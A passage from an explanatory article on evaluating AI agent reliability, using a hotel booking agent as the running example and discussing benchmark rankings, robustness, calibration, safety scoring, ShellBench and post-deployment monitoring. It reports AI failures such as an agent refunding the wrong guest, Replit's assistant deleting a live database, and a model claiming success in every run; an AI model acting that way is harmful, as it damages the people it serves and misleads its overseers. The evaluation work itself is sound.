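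Kapoor and colleagues argue that the choice of hidden test cases also limits what a developer can claim. Testing on unseen requests from one hotel is enough to support a claim about that hotel. A vendor that wants to sell the agent to other hotels needs to test it on hotels that were not used in development, with their own policies and room types.

### Rankings that change

Even under matched conditions, which of two systems performs better can depend on the type of task and the measure. Li and colleagues used the same tools, instructions and checks for every model on ThinkingBox-Bench. The table gives single-run success rates overall and at three of the five fictional companies.

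| Model | All tasks | Hotel group | Retailer | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 50.0% | 80.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 68.1% | 76.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 60.3% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 55.9% | 71.7% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 61.8% | 82.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 53.4% | 64.0% | 47.9% |

Of these six models, Claude Opus 5 has the highest overall success rate but the lowest at the hotel group. It scored 18 points below GPT-5.4 there, a gap more than three times the standard error of the difference and so unlikely to be due to chance. Kimi-K3 leads Opus 5 by only 1.5 points at the retailer, which could easily be due to chance, but Kimi-K3's weakness at the bank is real. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model not in the table, succeeded on 69% of the retailer's tasks and 8% of the car insurer's.

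The ranking also changes when an agent has to succeed every time. GPT-6 Astra is seven points behind GPT-5.4 on single runs, yet it passed 103 more of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs. If one success in 20 runs is enough, Kimi-K3 ranks above both.

A vendor could therefore truthfully present Opus 5, GPT-5.4 or Kimi-K3 as the best model, depending on which column it printed. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the measure and the mix of tasks before seeing any results. For a hotel whose guests get one try each, GPT-5.4 is the best choice by single-run rate on hotel tasks. If the hotel can hand over to staff the requests that a model regularly fails, it should also compare GPT-5.4 with Astra by the number of hotel tasks each completes in every run.

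## What the three measures leave out

Suppose the hotel tests two new booking agents on the same 100 refund requests. Each completes 90 without a retry and makes one ungrounded call in each of its ten failed runs. One agent looks up a booking reference that doesn't exist, finds nothing, tells the guest that it can't finish and passes the request to staff. The other uses a reference from somebody else's booking and refunds the wrong guest, and nobody finds out until a guest complains. The two agents have the same success rate, retry count and grounding error rate, but only the second loses the hotel money.

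The three measures don't show how much harm a failure does or whether the agent warns anyone about it. They also don't show how either agent would handle hurried, badly typed requests or a booking system that had changed since the test.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure all of this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study that introduced the outcome consistency score. Besides the five normal runs of each task described earlier, they tested the same 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench with reworded instructions, altered data formats and faulty tools. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was and used GPT-4o to check the log for broken rules. The scores are online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

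### Changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio:

robustness = min(success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate, 1)

They calculate it for three kinds of change:

- **Faults:** tool calls time out, return server errors or hit rate limits.
- **Environment:** the data keep their meaning but change their form. A field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
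- **Prompt:** GPT-4o rewrites each instruction in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

Rewording questions reduced agents' success more than technical faults did. Princeton's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page for GAIA, lists 12 of the 15 agents with a fault robustness of at least 0.99, but the median prompt robustness is 0.82. The median agent therefore lost 18% of its successes when the same question was reworded. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, where an agent that misreads a request still has only a few possible tool calls, than on GAIA, where a misreading can lead to an entirely different web search.

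However, the agents faced far fewer faults than the test's 20% fault rate suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a run of eight calls, the agent would see no faults 84% of the time, so even an agent that gave up at the first fault would score about 0.84. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that agents can handle a tool that fails often. With the much heavier faults in Mansoor and colleagues' office tools, an agent that retried directly completed only 64% of its customer tasks.

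Some of the rewording may also have changed the task. In one published example, a traveller's three checked bags become "a few bags with me", which could mean hand luggage. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results. An evaluator who copies this method should have a person read the paraphrases first.

Because robustness is a ratio, it can flatter a weak system. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives that model, released in 2024, an overall robustness of 0.98 on τ-bench, slightly above the 0.97 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5*. The published rates for both models fit 78 runs, or three per task, rather than the five per task that the paper describes. On that basis, the environment scores come from these counts:

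| | Normal successes | Successes with altered formats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 of 78 | 15 of 78 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 of 78 | 57 of 78 | 0.92 |

The older model's success rate was already low, so it could not fall far. A hotel that expects its booking system to change should compare the success rates under the altered formats, 19% and 73%, and use the ratio as a supplement.

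The counts also show that some scores rest on little evidence. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* gives a prompt robustness of 0.87, which corresponds to 41 successes instead of 47. Random variation between runs could alone produce that gap. Capping the score at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because the cap removes chance gains but not chance losses. An agent unaffected by rewording will therefore score a little under 1 on average.

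### Warning of failure

An agent that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can pass those requests to staff. After each agent had finished, Rabanser and colleagues asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with the outcomes in three ways.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. The evaluator sorts runs into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, averages the gaps weighted by the number of runs, and subtracts the result from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The study reports it as 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for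 success and 0 for failure.

Suppose two agents each complete seven of ten requests. One always states 70% confidence. The other states 95% on its seven successes and 30% on its three failures.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% or 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent that always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, so the hotel can't use its confidence to choose which requests to check. The other agent is less well calibrated, yet staff would catch every failure if they took over the three requests with the lowest confidence. The DeepSeek model that reported success in every robot run would also have a discrimination of 0.5.

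Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally risen on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has fallen in some of the newest models. One GAIA agent succeeds 79.2% of the time but has a discrimination of only 0.57, while another succeeds 25.7% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.76. The gains on τ-bench are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 and GPT-5.2 scores 0.57, but GPT-5.5 failed only 16 runs, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 even if all runs were independent. Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident runs worked no better than setting aside runs at random.

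The study used self-reported confidence because users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. Another problem is that a booking agent's report of low confidence at the end of a run comes too late if the agent has already issued the refund. Before each irreversible action, the hotel would have to ask the agent how confident it is, which the study did not test.

### Varying steps and costs

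An agent can reach the same outcome every time by different routes, which makes its work harder to audit. Suppose it looks up a booking, searches for rooms and changes the booking in one run, but searches before the lookup in another. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions, ignoring their order, so these runs would score 1. They also compare the order by counting the single-step edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. These runs differ by two edits and have three actions each, so their sequence consistency would be 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

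All 15 agents in the tracker score higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable planning. But some gap is likely even without it, because runs with the same order always have the same mix, while runs with the same mix can differ in order. A varying order is also harmless if the steps don't depend on one another, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the order measure where flexibility is useful.

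The score for consistent use of resources such as money, time and calls is e^(−r), where r is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If four runs of a task cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60, the mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the score for cost alone is e^(−1) = 0.37. Scores were noticeably lower on GAIA than on τ-bench, and for most models they fell as tasks got harder. A hotel that budgets from the average cost of easy requests may therefore misjudge the bill for difficult ones.

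### The severity of harm

To score safety, GPT-4o checks each τ-bench run against rules on matters such as verifying a customer's identity, charging correct amounts and making no unauthorised changes. Each run that breaks a rule gets a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average weight of those runs)

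The booking agent that stops and calls staff would score 1. The agent that refunds the wrong guest in 10% of runs would score 1 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.90 if the judge rates every wrong refund as high.

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 40% of its runs would also score 0.90. The weights count one serious violation as equal to four minor ones, but that ratio was chosen, not measured. If a wrong refund costs the hotel $200 and a minor lapse costs $1, the ratio should be 200 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. But the safety score is itself an average, so an evaluator should also publish the number of violations at each severity level and describe the worst ones.

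The most recent models break rules far less often than the oldest. Claude 3 Haiku broke rules in 64% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, which is a problem for a hotel. The severity scores are much weaker evidence. GPT-5.5's average severity weight of 0.6 comes from only five runs, at least one of which must have received the top weight.

The conclusion that most violations are of low or moderate severity also depends on how Rabanser and colleagues converted the judge's ratings. The judge rated severity from 0 to 10, using instructions in which 6 to 8 meant "high" and included exposing personal data. In the final calculation, scores in that band count as medium, with half the weight. The researchers acknowledge that the judging model has its own reliability problems and plan to have people validate the scores.

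They argue that tests like these could have revealed in advance the weaknesses behind several public failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to the incidents afterwards and did not test the systems involved.

### Safety failures in correct work: ShellBench

An agent can produce the right result and still do something it shouldn't. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in up to five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, for a total of 53,100 runs. Most tasks had criteria for both correctness and safety. In the clinic task, for example, the agent had to use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment without revealing the entry in its reply.

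Runs failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of all cases. Among the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed on safety. A grader that checked only correctness would have reported a success rate of 49% instead of 44%.

| Model | Success rate | Runs failing on safety | The same, among correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
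| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |

The Princeton study used only one harness per benchmark, so it leaves open whether its results are due to the models or the harnesses. ShellBench suggests that safety failures depend mostly on the model. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation between combinations of model and harness, and the choice of harness for 4.7%. ShellBench has no comparable data on confidence or reworded requests, so the question remains open for those.

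In these figures, "unsafe" covers very different outcomes. In a freight task, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, 79% failed a criterion about keeping a child's school pickup covered, but an answer that never mentioned the pickup also failed, so this criterion partly measures completeness. A run that left no files failed every criterion. Muse Wonder Full left none in 18.9% of its runs in the Claude Code harness, and these runs account for most of its 26.0% safety failure rate there. An agent that stopped and produced nothing therefore counted the same as one that recommended paying a bill twice, although this is how the hotel's two agents differ. Koc and colleagues say they have no principled way to measure harm.

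The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test. When people reviewed a sample of its safety verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. The overall rate may still be about right, because the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. The judge failed 6.0% of individual safety criteria, and correcting for both kinds of error gives 0.06 × 10/17 + 0.94 × 3/84 = 6.9%. This estimate is rough because people reviewed only 17 fails, and it doesn't identify which runs were unsafe.

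### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, the Brier score and robustness into one overall reliability score. As noted earlier, it has risen much less than accuracy. The rise over 24 months was moderate on τ-bench and almost nil on GAIA. The tracker's highest- and lowest-ranked agents, averaged over the two benchmarks, show where the differences lie:

| | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked |
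|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Even the weakest agent has a robustness of 0.92, so a third of the overall score has almost no room to rise. Most of the difference comes from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its measures as independent of it. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it would seem more predictable just by succeeding more often. A flat line for overall reliability beside a rising one for accuracy is therefore a poor summary. The separate results, such as the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, are better evidence that some kinds of reliability are not improving.

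The tracker also lacks the latest models. In late November 2026 it still listed 15 agents, and its newest models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April and May. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

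### Would enough capability make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising accuracy is enough to make an agent reliable only when accuracy is perfect or nearly so. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can safely claim complete confidence. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tasks as agents improve. Until agents get there, two with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user, for example if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

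Published scores show that agents with similar success rates can differ in robustness and safety. On GAIA, two agents with success rates of 33.2% and 34.4% have fault robustness scores of 0.62 and 1.00. In ShellBench, Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate is less than four points below GPT-6 Astra's, but it fails on safety more than twice as often. Leaving out runs that produced no files reduces the gap in safety failure rates from 11 points to about 7, which is still more than chance would explain.

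The objection has some merit for calibration and safety violations, since both have generally improved as models became more capable. It is weakest for severity, because a hotel can't tell from a 99.9% success rate whether the one failure in a thousand will end in an apology or in a refund to the wrong person.

### How much reliability is enough

An agent doesn't need to be as reliable if a person checks its work, which is why coding assistants became widely used despite frequent mistakes. If staff review every booking change and catch 90% of the errors, an agent that fails on 10% of requests leaves uncaught errors in only 1% of them. Without review, the agent would need a 99% success rate to do as well.

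That calculation works only if staff check before the change takes effect and catch 90%. Rabanser and colleagues warn that fluent output may lead people to trust an agent too much. The hotel can measure its reviewers' catch rate by slipping known errors into the queue.

Staff need not review everything the agent does. The hotel could let the agent search for rooms without review, require a staff member's approval for refunds, and send staff any request on which the agent reports low confidence. The last rule depends on good discrimination, so an agent with a score near 0.5 would send staff the wrong requests.

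Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a closed pilot, as aviation regulators do before an aircraft enters service. They don't say what the minimums should be. The aviation target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a test of a few hundred agent runs could not come close to demonstrating that level of safety.

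### Monitoring an agent in use

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can yet state those conditions for an agent, because it may encounter requests, web pages and tools that its designers never listed. A booking agent has a narrower job than a general assistant, but its guests, its policies and the underlying model all change. Live conversations can also run much longer than those used in tests. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after users reported hostile and erratic replies in long sessions.

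Some failures are so rare that they will probably appear only after deployment. If an agent refunds the wrong guest once in 1,000 requests, a test of 78 runs will miss the problem 92% of the time (0.999^78). A hotel chain that handles 200 requests a day would refund the wrong guest about once every five days.

Live requests come without an answer key, so the hotel needs other ways to keep its three measures up to date:

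- Staff grade a random sample of runs each week, using the same checks as in the original test, and compare the results with the agent's stated confidence.
- The log shows retries, tool errors and calls per run. A sudden change in any of them may mean that a tool or the model has changed.
- Staff record each incident with its severity, its cause and the conditions at the time.
- The hotel reruns its original tests after every change to the model, instructions or harness, and on a regular schedule in between.

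Weekly samples will rarely catch the most serious failures. If staff grade 100 runs, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. An automatic monitor can watch every run, but most of its alarms will be false. Suppose one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong refund, and the monitor catches 90% of wrong refunds but flags 5% of sound runs. In 1,000 requests, it will raise about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. The response to an alarm should depend on whether the action can be undone. Pausing a flagged refund delays it by a few minutes, but interrupting every flagged room search would make the agent tiresome to use.

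A second language model used as the monitor may miss the same errors as the agent. For the worst cases, a simple fixed rule is safer. If the booking system had accepted refunds only for the guest whose identity it had verified in that conversation, it would have blocked all ten wrong refunds, regardless of the agent's confidence.
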